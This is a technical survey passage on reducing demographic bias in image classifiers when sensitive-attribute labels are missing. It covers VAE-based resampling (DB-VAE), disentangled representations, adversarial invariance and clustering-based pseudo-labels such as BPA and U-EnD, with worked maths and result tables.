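A network can learn without labels how training examples differ. Photographs of faces, for instance, differ in pose, lighting, skin tone and hair, and a network trained to compress and reconstruct them will usually encode some of these differences. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Louizos and colleagues combined with sensitive labels, is a network of this kind. Other methods leave out those labels and rely on the structure the VAE finds. They either sample unusual examples more often or try to give each hidden property its own entry in the representation.

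### How a variational autoencoder works

For an input $x$, the encoder outputs $k$ means $\mu_j$ and $k$ variances $v_j$, one pair for each entry of $z$. These entries are the latent variables. The network draws a value for each of them,

$$z_j=\mu_j+\sqrt{v_j}\,\epsilon_j,\qquad \epsilon_j\sim N(0,1),$$

and the decoder turns $z$ into a reconstruction $\hat x$. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{VAE}}=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\beta\cdot\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(v_j+\mu_j^2-1-\ln v_j\right).$$

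The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's output distribution is from the prior, a standard normal distribution. For a single latent variable, it is zero if $\mu_j=0$ and $v_j=1$ for every input, in which case $z_j$ is pure noise. A variable with mean 2 and variance 0.1 adds about 2.7 to the sum. The encoder therefore uses a latent variable only if doing so lowers the reconstruction error by more than it raises the KL penalty. A plain VAE has $\beta=1$ and, with a suitably scaled reconstruction error, maximises a lower bound on the log probability of the training data.

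This loss does not determine what each latent variable represents. One might encode skin tone, and another might encode a mixture of pose and background.

### Sampling rare faces more often

Amini, Soleimany and colleagues, in *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure*, used a VAE in 2019 to train a face detector, a classifier that decides whether a picture contains a face. They were worried that a training set with plenty of faces might contain few with dark skin. Their debiasing variational autoencoder, or DB-VAE, has an encoder with $2k+1$ outputs: $k$ means, $k$ variances and the prediction $\hat y$. Its loss combines classification with the two parts of the VAE loss:

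$$L=c_1L_{\text{task}}(y,\hat y)+c_2\|x-\hat x\|_p+c_3L_{\text{KL}}(\mu,v).$$

The constants $c_1,c_2,c_3$ weight the three terms, and $p$ selects the norm (here the Euclidean norm, $p=2$). For pictures without a face, training uses just the classification term, because the aim is to balance only the faces.

At every epoch, meaning every pass through the training set, the algorithm does the following:

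1. It runs every training image through the encoder to get its latent variables.
2. It builds a histogram for each latent variable $i$. Let $\hat Q_i(z_i(x))$ be the share of images that fall in the same bin as image $x$.
3. It gives each image a sampling weight
$$W(x)\propto\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{\hat Q_i(z_i(x))+\alpha}.$$
4. It draws minibatches with these probabilities and updates the network on them.

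The encoder changes during training, so the histograms and the weights change too.

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly the method favours rare images. Take a single latent variable with a common bin that holds 90% of the images and a rare bin that holds 10%. If $\alpha=0.1$, a common image has weight $1/(0.9+0.1)=1$ and a rare one has weight $1/(0.1+0.1)=5$. The rare bin's share of a batch is then

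$$\frac{0.1\times5}{0.1\times5+0.9\times1}\approx36\%.$$

At $\alpha=0.01$ the weights are about 1.1 and 9.1, and the share rises to 48%. It approaches 50% as $\alpha$ approaches zero. A very large $\alpha$ makes all weights nearly equal, which is ordinary sampling.

### The test on parliamentarians

Amini and colleagues trained their model on 200,000 faces from CelebA and 200,000 pictures without people from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, setting aside 20% for validation. The ten faces with the lowest sampling weights had similar skin tone, hair colour and background, and all faced forward. The ten with the highest weights had hats or glasses, tilted heads, shadows and darker skin.

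They tested the detectors on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which contains photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from African and European countries, with comparable numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. They computed the accuracy for dark-skinned men, dark-skinned women, light-skinned men and light-skinned women, then took the mean and variance of the four accuracies. The ordinary detector had the same classification network but no decoder or resampling.

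| Detector | Mean accuracy in the four groups (%) | Variance across the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.13 | 28.84 |
| DB-VAE, $\alpha=0.1$ | 95.84 | 25.43 |
| DB-VAE, $\alpha=0.05$ | 96.47 | 18.08 |
| DB-VAE, $\alpha=0.01$ | 97.13 | 9.49 |
| DB-VAE, $\alpha=0.001$ | 97.36 | 9.43 |

Accuracy improved most for dark-skinned men and stayed nearly constant for light-skinned men. Dark-skinned men still never reached the level of light-skinned men, which the paper attributes to the small number of dark male faces in the training set. Resampling only shows the network the same few photographs more often.

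The mean and variance of the four group accuracies also allow an estimate of worst-group accuracy. Since no accuracy can exceed 100%, a mean of 95.13% and a variance of 28.84 imply that the lowest is between about 86% and 87%. At $\alpha=0.001$, the same calculation gives about 92%. Both estimates assume that the variance is the average squared deviation from the mean.

Comparing the DB-VAE with the ordinary detector doesn't isolate the effect of resampling, because the DB-VAE also adds a decoder. But the four DB-VAE models share one architecture, and their variance still falls as $\alpha$ shrinks, so resampling probably accounts for most of the gain. The accuracy measure is a bigger problem. Amini and colleagues call it precision, but every photograph in the benchmark shows a face, and a detector was counted as correct if it found a face anywhere in the picture, so false alarms could not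 lower the score. A detector that simply reported faces more often would also have improved on this test.

### Where the histograms go wrong

A joint histogram over dozens of latent variables would have far more bins than images. Amini and colleagues therefore multiply separate histograms, one per variable, which is correct only if the variables are independent. If they are correlated, the resampling weights can be too large or too small.

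Suppose two latent variables always agree, so that 10% of the images are in the rare bin of both. At $\alpha=0.01$, the product counts the same rarity twice, and these images make up 88% of a batch instead of the 48% they would make up if it were counted once. The product can also miss a rare combination, which is worse for fairness. Suppose half of the faces are male and half have dark skin, but only 1% are dark-skinned men and only 1% are light-skinned women. Both histograms are flat, so every image has the same weight and the method doesn't sample either small group more often.

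The product also gives especially high weight to images that are unusual in several ways. With the bins of the earlier example and $\alpha=0.01$, an image in the rare bin for three variables has 566 times the weight of one in the common bin for all three. A person with a hat, sunglasses and a tilted head may therefore appear far more often than someone who differs from the majority only in skin tone.

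The DB-VAE uses rarity as a stand-in for disadvantage and never checks which images the classifier gets wrong. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias on Facial Expression Recognition* (Amigo Galán, Rivas Perea and Marks, 2023) provides some evidence on how closely rarity and disadvantage are related. Its dataset contained 32,900 photographs of eight facial expressions, from 9,049 of happiness to 130 of contempt. An ordinary network recognised only 33% of sad faces, although sadness was the second most common expression. It recognised 62% of surprised faces, which were less common but easier to identify by their open mouths and wide eyes.

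The DB-VAE still helped somewhat. Over ten runs, average accuracy across the eight expressions rose from 35.6% to 38.0%, while overall accuracy fell from 47.75% to 46.67%. Accuracy rose from 21.5% to 34.1% for disgust and from zero to 6.9% for contempt, but fell from 40.7% to 33.9% for neutral faces. This is a weak test of debiasing without labels because the rare groups were the task classes, which a developer already has labels for and could have balanced directly.

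*Adaptation and Generalization for Unknown Sensitive Factors of Variations* (2021) describes a method that adds new images to a classifier's training data instead of repeating old ones. A generative adversarial network produces these artificial images from inputs that control visible properties. The network is trained with normally distributed inputs, so extreme values are rare. To generate the new images, the method instead draws the input for one property uniformly between −2 and 2. Someone has to choose that property, so the method is less automatic than the DB-VAE.

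### One entry for each hidden factor

Resampling does not stop the representation from mixing skin tone with other factors. Researchers in disentanglement want each entry of $z$ to encode a single underlying factor, such as an object's colour or position. A classifier could then use the entries relevant to its task and ignore the one for the sensitive attribute.

Most methods for this modify the VAE loss. One of them, β-VAE, sets $\beta$ above 1, which keeps the encoder closer to a prior with independent entries. FactorVAE adds a penalty on total correlation,

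$$\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big),$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of $z$ over the whole dataset. The penalty is zero when the entries are independent. To estimate it, FactorVAE shuffles each entry separately between examples, which destroys any dependence, and trains a classifier to distinguish shuffled from real representations.

Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, asked whether disentanglement makes predictions fairer when nobody has recorded the sensitive attribute. They assumed that the task label $y$ and the sensitive attribute $s$ are independent. Their Theorem 1 states that, even under this assumption, a classifier whose predictions follow the true probabilities, $p(\hat y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$, can violate demographic parity if $x$ mixes $y$ and $s$.

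A simple example shows why. Let $y$ and $s$ be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let $x=y+s$. (The paper's own proof uses $x=\min(y,s)$.) If $x=0$ then $y$ must be 0, and if $x=2$ then $y$ must be 1. If $x=1$, both values of $y$ are equally likely. When $s=0$, $x$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the share of positive predictions is

$$\tfrac12\times0+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=25\%.$$

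When $s=1$, $x$ is 1 or 2, and the share is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times1=75\%$.

No encoder can repair this, because $x=1$ doesn't determine which of the two coins came up 1. Parity would require the same rate of positive predictions for $x=0$ as for $x=2$, the only two values that determine $y$. Every classifier that satisfies it has an accuracy of 50%, compared with 75% for predictions drawn from $p(y\mid x)$. The lower bound of Zhao and Gordon doesn't capture this loss, because the two groups have equal base rates and the bound is therefore zero. Accuracy drops because $x$ has lost information. A disentangled representation can help only if $y$ and $s$ can both be recovered from the input but are hard to extract.

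Photographs and renderings usually do contain them separately. Locatello and colleagues took 12,600 trained models, covering six VAE variants, six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets. The datasets show simple shapes, cars, toys and three-dimensional scenes, and every factor is known. For each model they treated every pair of factors in turn as $y$ and $s$, and trained a classifier (gradient-boosted decision trees) on 10,000 representations with labels for $y$ only. Their measure was

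$$\text{unfairness}(\hat y)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\mathrm{TV}\big(p(\hat y),\,p(\hat y\mid s)\big),$$

the average total variation distance between the overall predictions and the predictions for each of the $|S|$ values of $s$. For a yes-or-no prediction and two equally large groups, this is half the parity gap. It equals 0.25 in the coin example.

On five of the seven datasets, unfairness reached 15% to 25% for some representations, even though $y$ and $s$ were independent. Unfairness also varied a lot between models. Higher values of five of six common disentanglement scores correlated with lower unfairness on all seven datasets. The correlation was strongest for DCI Disentanglement, which measures how far each entry of $z$ helps to predict only one factor.

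More disentangled representations also produced more accurate classifiers. Since errors are one source of unfairness, this alone could explain the link between disentanglement and fairness. To check this, Locatello and colleagues took the five models closest in accuracy to each model and subtracted their average disentanglement score and average unfairness from that model's own values. The link weakened but mostly remained. It disappeared for four of the six disentanglement scores on SmallNORB, a dataset of toy photographs, and for two on Shapes3D, a dataset of rendered scenes.

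Another way to choose a model is by classifier accuracy. Among models trained with the same seed on the same dataset, the one with the most accurate classifier was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time. A developer could do this with task labels alone, but the rule depends on $y$ and $s$ being independent. If gender predicts blond hair in the training data, a classifier can gain accuracy by using gender, and choosing the most accurate one may make the results less fair.

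### Entangled models that fit equally well

The idea of disentangling factors without supervision has a more basic problem. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone cannot distinguish a disentangled representation from a thoroughly entangled one. Suppose the true factors $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and standard normal, and define

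$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Then $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and standard normal, although each depends on both factors. A decoder that first converts $u$ back into $z$ produces the same images with the same frequencies, so both models have the same likelihood and no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them. The theorem extends this result from rotated normal variables to any prior with a density and independent entries, for which infinitely many such transformations exist.

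In practice, a method can still succeed if the assumptions built into its network or training procedure suit the data. Locatello and colleagues used more than 12,000 models to test how reliably this happens. On average, the choice of VAE variant explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Variant and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, which often let a run with poor settings outscore one with good settings.

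Researchers also needed labels to tell which runs had succeeded. Reconstruction error and other label-free quantities had no consistent relation to the scores. Settings that had worked on one dataset, when reused on a random dataset and judged by the same score, did at least as well as a random model in only 59.3% of trials. The penalties made the sampled latent variables nearly uncorrelated, but researchers usually use the means $\mu_j$ as the representation, and for most methods the means became more correlated as the penalty grew.

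Locatello (2021) reports in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* that labeling 0.01% to 0.5% of the data, even imprecisely, was enough to train and identify disentangled models on the same seven datasets.

### When the factors are correlated

The factors discussed so far are independent, but those in fairness problems are usually correlated, and then the VAE's objective works against disentanglement. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, illustrate this with foot length and body height. If separate latent variables encoded the two, a model with an independent prior would often generate tall people with tiny feet. The training data contain very few such people, so the model would assign them too much probability. They prove that a model with an independent prior can match the distribution of correlated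 data only if its representation is entangled.

The size of the penalty is easy to calculate for two normally distributed factors with correlation $\rho$. The best disentangled model loses

$$-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$$

in average log probability per example, which is 0.51 at $\rho=0.8$. An entangled model avoids the loss by using one latent variable for overall size and another for the mismatch between feet and height, since the two are uncorrelated.

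Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, most of them on images in which they had deliberately correlated two factors. In Shapes3D, they correlated object size with viewing angle. At the strongest correlation, the pair had an average entanglement score of 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for other pairs and 0.08 for the same pair without the correlation. In many of these models, one latent variable followed the direction in which size and angle vary together, and another followed deviations from it. Unfairness increased with the strength of the correlation.

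*Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) shows that if each latent variable captures exactly one factor, and each factor taken alone has the right frequencies in the training data, then sampling from the independent prior generates data without the unwanted correlations. Such a disentangled model could generate the missing blond men, but maximum likelihood training penalizes it for doing so.

Träuble and colleagues corrected a trained model using labels for the two correlated factors in just 100 images. They found the two entangled entries in its representation, fitted a linear regression from them to the true factors, and replaced them with the predictions. This lowered the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels lowered it only slightly further, to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differ in a single factor also worked well, even without labels for which factor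 differed. Such pairs are easy to get from a video of a robot arm, but not for an attribute like race, which can't be changed between two photos of the same person.

Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, accept that labels are necessary and use them to fix the meaning of some entries. Their FFVAE divides the representation into a general part $z$ and a sensitive part $u$, with one entry $u_j$ for each sensitive attribute $s_j$. Training maximises

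$$\mathbb E\big[\log p(x\mid z,u)+\lambda\log p(s\mid u)\big]-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z,u)\,\Big\|\,q(z)\prod_jq(u_j)\Big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z,u\mid x)\,\|\,p(z,u)\big).$$

The term with $\lambda$ makes each $u_j$ predict its attribute, and the term with $\gamma$ makes the sensitive entries independent of each other and of $z$. A user can later delete the entries for gender and age to get predictions that ignore both, and this requires no gender or age labels for new people.

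Creager and colleagues tested the methods on a synthetic dataset with correlated shape and position, where the task was to predict position and shape was the sensitive attribute. FFVAE removed almost the whole parity gap with little loss of accuracy, while β-VAE and FactorVAE reduced it by no more than about 0.05. β-VAE and FactorVAE train without sensitive labels, but the researchers still needed those labels to find the entry most correlated with shape before deleting it.

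The real photographs in CelebA were harder. With heavy makeup as the target and combinations of gender, eyeglasses and chubbiness as sensitive groups, FFVAE did better than β-VAE in many groups but not all. *README* (2020), which introduces another method that uses sensitive labels, also compared earlier methods on CelebA. In its results, β-VAE and FactorVAE were only slightly fairer than a plain VAE, and FFVAE was fairer than both.

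Most recent work still uses sensitive-attribute labels. *FairDRL-ST* (2025), a method for predicting how people move through cities, splits the latent code in a similar way but gives the decoder the true sensitive attribute and trains an adversary to remove it from the other part of the code. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) discourages its VAE's latent variable from encoding the sensitive attribute by adding a maximum mean discrepancy penalty, which also requires labels to compute.

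### Separating what the task needs

Task labels offer another way to divide a representation, into what the task needs and everything else. Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance*, use an ordinary autoencoder, not a variational one. It has two outputs, $e_1$ and $e_2$. A classifier predicts $y$ from $e_1$ alone. A decoder reconstructs $x$ from $e_2$ and $\tilde e_1$, a copy of $e_1$ in which random entries are zero. The training loss is

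$$100\,L_{\text{task}}(y;e_1)+0.1\,L_{\text{rec}}(x;\tilde e_1,e_2)+L_{\text{dis}}(e_1,e_2).$$

Because noise makes $\tilde e_1$ unreliable, the decoder reconstructs $x$ better when information about $x$ is in $e_2$. Without the noise, all the information could go into $e_1$, leaving $e_2$ empty. The information that predicts $y$ must still be in $e_1$ for the classifier to use it. Two adversaries are trained to predict $e_2$ from $e_1$ and $e_1$ from $e_2$, and $L_{\text{dis}}$ penalises the encoder when they succeed, so the same information should not end up in both.

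This works well when the unwanted factor is unrelated to the task. In one experiment, the network learned to recognise 38 people under five lighting directions from one photograph of each person in each lighting. It reached 95% accuracy, compared with 89% for the best of three methods that used lighting labels. A probe recovered the lighting direction from $e_1$ with 24% accuracy, close to the 20% expected from guessing. From $e_2$, it reached 89%. For the two supervised methods with a reported figure, the probe reached 57%.

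Training a model with labels for one factor can make it worse at handling another. Jaiswal and colleagues trained models on rotated digits and tested them on digits with thicker or thinner strokes. With the thickest strokes, their method recognised 60.6% of the digits, an ordinary network 53.4%, and a method that had used rotation labels to learn to ignore rotation 51.9%.

But a bias attribute is correlated with the task label by definition. Gender helps to predict blond hair in CelebA, so training the classifier draws gender into $e_1$. The adversaries don't prevent this, because they only discourage $e_1$ and $e_2$ from sharing information, and the heavy weight on the task loss favours encoding gender in $e_1$. The 2018 paper says that the method was not designed for fair representations. In the extended version, *Unified Adversarial Invariance*, Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2019) go further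 and state that such methods can discard only factors uncorrelated with the target. They therefore add an adversary trained on labels for the biasing factor. Zhu, Xie and Abd-Almageed (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Invariant Representation Learning Via Disentangling Known and Unknown Nuisance Factors*, likewise reserve separate parts of the representation for known and unknown nuisance factors, and rely on weak supervision.

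### Using a latent variable in place of the attribute

A latent variable can also take the place of the missing label. *Fairness without the sensitive attribute via Causal Variational Autoencoder* (Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, 2021) does this with a method called SRCVAE. As Wang and colleagues explain, the developer supplies a causal graph that separates the variables influenced by the sensitive attribute from those that are not. A VAE built on this graph infers the latent variable, and an adversary then penalises predictions correlated with it. Grari and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods at the same level of fairness on two real datasets.

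The causal graph supplies the assumptions that disentanglement without labels lacks, but it also requires the developer to have an attribute in mind and to know which variables it affects. And even a good guess at the attribute does not guarantee fairness towards the attribute itself. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves this for the best possible guess from $x$, the more probable value of $s$. A small example of this kind has four equally common types of people:

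| Type | Probability that $s=1$ | Best guess | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | No |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | Yes |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | No |

The guess is right for 75% of people. Half of each guessed group receives a yes, so the decisions exactly satisfy demographic parity with respect to the guess. But 65% of people with $s=1$ receive a yes, compared with 35% of those with $s=0$. An adversary given only the guesses would not detect this gap.

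## Inferring bias labels by clustering the features of a biased model

A VAE organises its latent variables around whatever helps it to reconstruct the input, and that need not be the attribute a classifier misuses. An ordinary classifier trained on the skewed data is a more direct place to look. If it uses gender to recognise blond hair, its features must contain gender, and a clustering algorithm may be able to find it there. Most methods built on this idea go through the same steps:

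1. Train an ordinary network on the task labels. This is the biased model.
2. Run the images through it and keep the representation $z$ of each one, often called its features.
3. Cluster the features, usually with k-means, which places $k$ centres so that the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre is as small as possible.
4. Use each example's cluster as its pseudo-label, a guess at the value of the bias attribute.
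5. Train a second network with a method that normally needs bias labels, such as Group DRO or EnD, and give it the pseudo-labels.

### Why clusters tend to follow the bias

The biased model's error rates give a lower bound on how much its features reveal about the attribute. Among blond people, the error rate is the rate of "not blond" predictions, so the bound on the parity gap applies here too. The error rates of blond men and blond women can differ by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' features.

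In the CelebA experiment of Seo and colleagues, accuracy was 41.02% for blond men and averaged 80.42% over the four groups. Accuracy on the other two groups can't exceed 100%, so it was at least 80.66% for blond women. The total variation distance (TV) between the feature distributions of blond men and blond women is therefore at least 0.39, which means some classifier on these features could tell the two groups apart with a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) made a similar argument in *No Subclass Left Behind* for GEORGE, the forerunner of this family of methods. They argued that if a model's error differs between two subclasses of a class, its feature space must separate them to some degree.

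But k-means won't necessarily find a difference that some classifier could detect. It splits the data along the direction of greatest spread, which over a whole dataset often separates the task classes. A network that has learned to recognise blond hair gives blond and non-blond people different features, so two clusters may just reproduce hair colour. Those pseudo-labels are useless because they duplicate the task labels. One remedy is to cluster each class separately, so that hair colour can't account for the differences. Another is to take the features from early in training, before the network has learned much beyond the bias.

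Small groups are a further difficulty. Suppose that, within one class, gender shifts the features by a distance $d$, while an unrelated property such as pose spreads them along another direction with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a share $p$ of the class is male, splitting it by gender lowers the average squared distance to the centres by $p(1-p)d^2$. Splitting it by pose lowers it by $(2/\pi)\sigma^2\approx0.64\sigma^2$ if pose is normally distributed. With two clusters, k-means therefore prefers gender only if

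$$d>\sigma\sqrt{\frac{0.64}{p(1-p)}}.$$

The rarer a group is, the further it has to be from the other group before k-means gives it its own cluster. For equally large groups, $d$ has to exceed $1.6\sigma$. CelebA's training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, according to *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), so $p$ is 5.7% and $d$ has to exceed $3.4\sigma$.

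To deal with this, GEORGE over-clusters, dividing each class into more clusters than the expected number of subclasses. It then runs Group DRO on the clusters. On CelebA this raised worst-group accuracy from 40.3% to only 53.7%, mainly because the clusters were inaccurate. For blond men their precision, the share of a cluster's images that really show the group, was 0.14. With pretrained features in place of the biased model's own, precision rose to 0.93 and worst-group accuracy to 87.3%. So clustering could work well, but the features of an ordinary CelebA classifier separated blond men too poorly for it.

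### Weighting clusters by loss and size

Seo and colleagues keep the biased model's features and change what happens in the second training run. They train an ImageNet-pretrained network on the task for 100 epochs and cluster the images within each class using k-means with $K=8$. They call the clusters bias pseudo-attributes, and the method BPA for short. A fresh network then learns the task with a weight on every example. If cluster $k$ has $N_k$ examples and their current average loss is $L_k$, each of them has the weight

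$$\omega_k=\frac{L_k}{N_k}.$$

If one cluster has 900 examples with an average loss of 0.1 and another has 100 with an average loss of 0.9, the weights per example are $0.1/900\approx0.00011$ and $0.9/100=0.009$, a ratio of 1 to 81. Size and loss each contribute a factor of nine. The small cluster holds 10% of the examples and gets 90% of the total weight. Training updates the weights as the losses change, and if the two losses become equal, the ratio falls to 1 to 9 and both clusters have the same total weight.

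The formula has a simple interpretation. Because the network treats the weights as constants when it computes a gradient, the gradient is, apart from the normalisation and averaging of the weights,

$$\sum_k\frac{L_k}{N_k}\sum_{i\in k}\nabla\ell_i=\sum_kL_k\nabla L_k=\tfrac12\nabla\sum_kL_k^2.$$

BPA therefore roughly minimises the sum of the squared cluster losses. This is a compromise between plain balancing, which would minimise the sum of the losses, and Group DRO, which minimises the largest loss. The compromise is probably sensible when the clusters are guesses, because one odd cluster with a high loss can't dominate the objective.

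BPA raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA's blond-hair target from 41.02% to 82.54%, compared with 87.86% for Group DRO, which used true gender labels. The table lists worst-group accuracy (%) for this and other CelebA targets, all with gender as the bias attribute. Class weighting gives rarer task classes more weight and uses no information about the bias.

| Target | Ordinary network | Class weighting | GEORGE | BPA | Group DRO (true labels) |
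|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 41.02 | 53.58 | 65.45 | 82.54 | 87.86 |
| Heavy makeup | 17.35 | 28.86 | 9.09 | 39.84 | 21.36 |
| Necklace | 2.72 | 30.36 | 13.82 | 41.93 | 24.34 |
| Average of 26 targets | 36.84 | 58.00 | 50.39 | 67.76 | 68.02 |

BPA and Group DRO are practically tied on average. In Seo and colleagues' main results, which cover 22 of these targets, BPA averages 69.84% and Group DRO 69.68%; four more targets in the appendix reverse the order. For necklaces and heavy makeup, BPA beats Group DRO by about 18 points. Guessed groups are unlikely to carry more information about gender than true ones, so I read these cases as a weakness of Group DRO as trained here. Group DRO ignores group size, and a large network can memorise small groups.

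Class weighting alone achieves about two thirds of BPA's average gain over the ordinary network. Necklaces, double chins and grey hair are rare in these photographs, and much of what looks like gender bias in the worst group is due to a shortage of positive examples. For blond hair, class weighting achieves only 30% of the gain, so the clusters matter much more there.

Seo and colleagues also tested each factor of the weight separately on blond hair. Worst-group accuracy was 57.44% with the loss alone and 76.55% with the inverse cluster size alone. Cluster size matters more, which fits the success of class weighting, because weighting clusters formed within classes by inverse size also partly balances the classes. For the six targets without a noticeable gender bias, such as smiling and eyeglasses, BPA still raised average worst-group accuracy from 80.97% to 84.10%.

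The results are weaker on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. BPA raised worst-group accuracy from 62.39% to 71.39%, while Group DRO with true labels reached 80.82%.

BPA has an advantage when a dataset contains several biases, since nobody has to choose among them. Seo and colleagues defined groups by gender alone and by gender combined with each of seven other attributes, such as makeup or a beard. Averaged over these eight definitions, unbiased accuracy on blond hair was 80.29% for the ordinary network and 90.79% for a single BPA model. Group DRO averaged 87.83%, although it had the right labels and a separate model for each definition. Group DRO did worst with gender and heavy makeup, at 81.09%, perhaps because groups defined by gender, makeup and hair color can be tiny.

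In a separate test, Group DRO was trained with only gender labels, while the test groups combined gender with one of 25 other attributes. BPA scored 0.4 to 3.3 points higher than Group DRO on seven of eight targets and slightly lower on blond hair. So a label for one bias attribute still helps considerably when the test groups also involve other attributes.

### Catching the model while it is most biased

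Barbano and colleagues combine the pipeline with EnD, which pushes apart the representations of examples with the same bias value, and call the result U-EnD. They rely on the biased model having learned the bias so thoroughly that it dominates the features, rather than clustering within classes. Following earlier work, they call a bias malignant if it is easier for the network to learn than the task, and benign if the network learns the task anyway. A malignant bias must also be strongly correlated with the target, because otherwise the shortcut fails too often during training to be useful.

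After training the biased model, U-EnD computes its features for a validation set, compresses them with PCA and runs k-means on the result. Barbano and colleagues use validation images because the network may have overfitted the training images. They try every $k$ from 2 to 15 and keep the one with the best silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster, $a$, with its distance to the nearest other cluster, $c$:

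$$\frac{c-a}{\max(a,c)}.$$

The score is close to 1 for compact, well-separated clusters. Each training image then gets the pseudo-label of the nearest cluster centre. EnD runs with these pseudo-labels, and the validation set is used again to tune EnD's two weights, $\alpha$ for pushing features apart and $\beta$ for pulling them together.

The main test by Barbano and colleagues uses Biased-MNIST, in which each digit is assigned a background colour. An image has its digit's colour with probability $\rho$, and otherwise one of the other nine colours. In the test set, colour and digit are unrelated. They took the pseudo-labels from the biased model either after 10 epochs or after the full 80 epochs of training. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

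| Correlation $\rho$ | Untreated network | U-EnD, labels after 80 epochs | U-EnD, labels after 10 epochs | EnD with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | 89.10 | 88.05 | 93.48 | 96.02 |
| 0.995 | 72.10 | 74.39 | 92.92 | 93.92 |
| 0.997 | 33.40 | 82.16 | 85.94 | 83.70 |
| 0.999 | 10.40 | 53.90 | 55.29 | 52.30 |

At $\rho=0.999$ the untreated network does no better than guessing among ten digits, because it classifies by colour instead of shape. Its features therefore form accurate colour clusters, and U-EnD does as well as EnD with true bias labels. At 0.990 and 0.995 the network eventually learns the digits, so its features late in training follow the target. Pseudo-labels from that stage are nearly useless, while the early ones still work. Barbano and colleagues write that U-EnD always improves significantly on the baseline, but at 0.990 the late version is a point below it. This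 contradicts the claim, though I wouldn't call it evidence of harm, because the difference is small and the untreated figures come from an earlier paper.

To follow this change during training, Barbano and colleagues define a measure of biasness, $\phi$: the share of bias-conflicting images for which the network predicts the digit that the colour suggests. If the network makes no other errors, its prediction agrees with the colour on all bias-aligned images and on a share $\phi$ of the others, so

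$$P(\hat y=b)=\rho+\phi(1-\rho),\qquad \phi=\frac{P(\hat y=b)-\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

For example, if $\rho=0.99$ and the predictions agree with the colour on 99.6% of images, then $\phi=0.6$. Barbano and colleagues found that $\phi$ is highest in the first epochs and falls later if the correlation isn't too strong. This supports early stopping, but a developer without bias labels has to choose the epoch some other way, because computing $\phi$ requires $b$.

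Early stopping is now also common in methods that don't use clustering. BISE looks for an unbiased subnetwork inside an ordinary network. For data without bias labels, *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) describes a version that trains a second network on CelebA for a single epoch and uses that network's predictions directly as bias labels.

Barbano and colleagues also tested the effect of bad pseudo-labels. At $\rho=0.995$, they set every pseudo-label equal to the digit. Accuracy was 72.25%, close to the untreated model's 72.10%, because tuning on the validation set had driven $\alpha$ towards zero and almost eliminated the harmful term. Random pseudo-labels gave a lower accuracy of 66.68%.

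That protection depends on the validation set being unbiased. For Biased-MNIST, Barbano and colleagues made such a set by colouring 30% of the original training images at random. For CelebA, they drew equally many images from each combination of target and gender, about 277 per group going by the group sizes above, which requires gender labels. A balanced set also makes clustering easier, because blond men are then half of the blond people instead of 5.7%, and by the earlier calculation k-means can find them at less than half the distance. Barbano and colleagues later published the work in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*, and the abstract still describes the framework as fully unsupervised, although only the training is.

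On CelebA, U-EnD did better than no treatment but worse than EnD with true labels. For hair colour, unbiased accuracy was 70.25% for the ordinary network, 84.39% for U-EnD with labels from epoch 30, and 91.21% for EnD. In the two bias-conflicting groups, accuracy was 52.52%, 72.53% and 87.45% respectively. Learning from Failure, which reweights examples without clustering them, matched U-EnD on unbiased accuracy and reached 81.24% in the bias-conflicting groups. Earlier pseudo-labels didn't help on CelebA. For heavy makeup, unbiased accuracy was 67.59% with labels from epoch 30 and 72.22% with labels from epoch 50. The evidence for stopping early therefore comes mainly from the experiments on coloured digits.

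The strangest results come from IMDB Face, a collection of photographs of people in film, labeled by age and gender. Barbano and colleagues split it into a set with only women under 30 and men over 40, and a set with only men under 30 and women over 40. They trained on one set and tested on the other.

| Predicted attribute | Training set | Ordinary network | EnD with true labels | U-EnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
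| Gender | Young women, older men | 59.86 | 65.49 | 81.32 |
| Gender | Young men, older women | 57.84 | 69.40 | 78.10 |
| Age | Young women, older men | 54.30 | 76.04 | 80.41 |
| Age | Young men, older women | 48.91 | 74.25 | 70.82 |

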